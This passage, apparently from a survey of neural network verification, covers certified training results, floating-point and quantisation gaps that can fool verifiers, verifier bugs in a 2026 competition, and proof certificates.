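with α between 0 and 1. Melis and colleagues replace the attack term with a comparison to a second network, which they have already trained on adversarial examples. The new network has to give the same answer on an attacked image as this teacher gives on the original. They report state-of-the-art certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks.

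Interval arithmetic gives the loosest bound available, but according to work that Melis and colleagues cite, tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise, and training on them alone has consistently given worse results.

A verifier still has to check the finished network because the combined loss is not a bound. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks of this kind, including the CIFAR-10 classifier from the first section, with the same limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

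| Images and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

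The colour-image classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified at 8/255 got only about 27% of its images right, so accuracy at that distance has roughly doubled. It is still well below the 91.31% ordinary accuracy of the network-in-network classifier that Bastani and colleagues tested in 2016.

At 8/255 the verifier settled nearly every image, so most of the gap between 57.19% and 35.49% must come from real adversarial examples. Timeouts matter more at 2/255, where the wide network could be right and robust on anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61% of images, and the standard network on 66.04% to 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which network is more robust.

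Checking all six networks produced 2,994 timeouts, totaling about 35 days of running time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) computed certified accuracies on a cluster with four high-end graphics processors in each machine.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Proofs about real numbers may not hold for deployed networks, which round every result. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, a number has 24 binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Suppose one unit adds 16,777,216 to the constant 1 and a later unit subtracts it again, giving a result c. With real numbers c is 1, but in single precision it is 0. Now let the small network output

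y + 3·(1 - c)

A verifier that reasons about real numbers can prove that the network's output never exceeds 2.5 on the square. But in single precision, the network outputs at least 3 on every input.

Several groups have exploited this kind of gap. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) that rounding errors can mislead even a complete verifier. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), gave efficient ways to find inputs that two verifiers had wrongly ruled out.

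Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier that rounds carefully can guarantee correct bounds on the real-number output, yet those bounds can exclude what the deployed network computes, because that also depends on the precision and the order of the additions. In the example, adding 1 after subtracting the large number would give the right answer. They built networks that detect these details of the deployment environment and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that bounding the deployed output takes significantly more computation.

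These networks were designed to deceive, so the attacks matter most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. In an ordinary trained network, rounding is more likely to matter when the proof succeeds by a tiny margin.

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which tool is right. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints within a small tolerance. On the small network, y never exceeds 2, but if x1 could be 1.0001 instead of 1, y would reach 2.0002. One tool could prove the property and another could refute it, and both would be correct under the rules. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the network's output breaks the property only up to a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

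### Quantised networks

Many devices quantise a network, storing its numbers as small integers, which makes rounding errors much larger. Suppose the small network rounds each hidden output to the nearest half and the class boundary is 1.9. At the input (0.8, 0), both hidden outputs round from 0.8 to 1, so y becomes 2 instead of 1.6. Rounding shrinks the robustness radius around (0, 0) from 0.95 to 0.75, so a proof that the real-number network is robust up to a distance of 0.9 would not hold for the quantised one.

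Constraints can encode rounding exactly, as they did in the fixed-point method with its table of sigmoid values, but this makes the problem harder in theory. In 2021, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the property is written in bit-vector logic, which describes numbers as strings of bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

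This result depends on how many bits the numbers may have. A bit-vector formula can declare a million-bit number in a few characters, so a counterexample may be far longer than the formula. If every number has 8 bits, a counterexample is a short list of integers that can be checked by running the network, so the problem is in NP. The theorem therefore rules out a fast general method but doesn't show that 8-bit networks are harder to verify than ReLU networks with real numbers.

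### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. alpha,beta-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark that its own team had designed to catch unsound tools. These counts include counterexamples that were missing or failed the check, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

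False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox samples the input region and declares a property proved if the sampled outputs stay well within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs and penalised it for only two answers. Many of the 204 properties do hold, since other tools proved them by sound methods, but the scoring could not distinguish proofs from good guesses based on sampling.

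Some ways of testing a verifier don't require comparing it with other tools. One benchmark turns 3SAT problems with known answers into networks, using a construction based on the one by Katz and colleagues. ACT compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network. For example, if a tool reported an upper bound of 1.8 for y on the square, running the small network at (1, 0) would reveal the bug, because y is larger than 1.8 there. Passing such tests doesn't prove that a verifier has no errors.

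### Certificates

A verifier can instead output a certificate, which is a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. For the small network and the boundary of 2.5, a certificate could list the three cases that branch and bound arrived at:

- Unit 1 is off. Then y = a2, and adding a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 to half of z2 ≤ 2 gives y ≤ 2.
- Unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off. Then y = x1 + x2, and adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
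- Both units are on. Then y = 2·x1, and doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each inequality is valid and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, which were too slow for Reluplex, because it doesn't search for the cases or the multipliers and so has far fewer steps. Such a check would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 and whose developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

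A certificate grows with the number of cases it must justify, and Beta-CROWN can need hundreds of thousands of cases to prove one property. A verifier that works on a simplified network must also justify the simplification, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) covers such proofs. The checker may also contain bugs, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have worked on a certified checker, cited in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates in the competition as a long-term goal.

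Another approach is to prove that the verifier's own code is correct, as *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) did for a program that certifies robustness. On digits, the program's certified accuracy came within 0.3 percentage points of 95.7%, the best result from unverified tools. On CIFAR-10, it was about 30 points behind the most advanced networks of its type, perhaps because fully connected ReLU networks lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on photographs.
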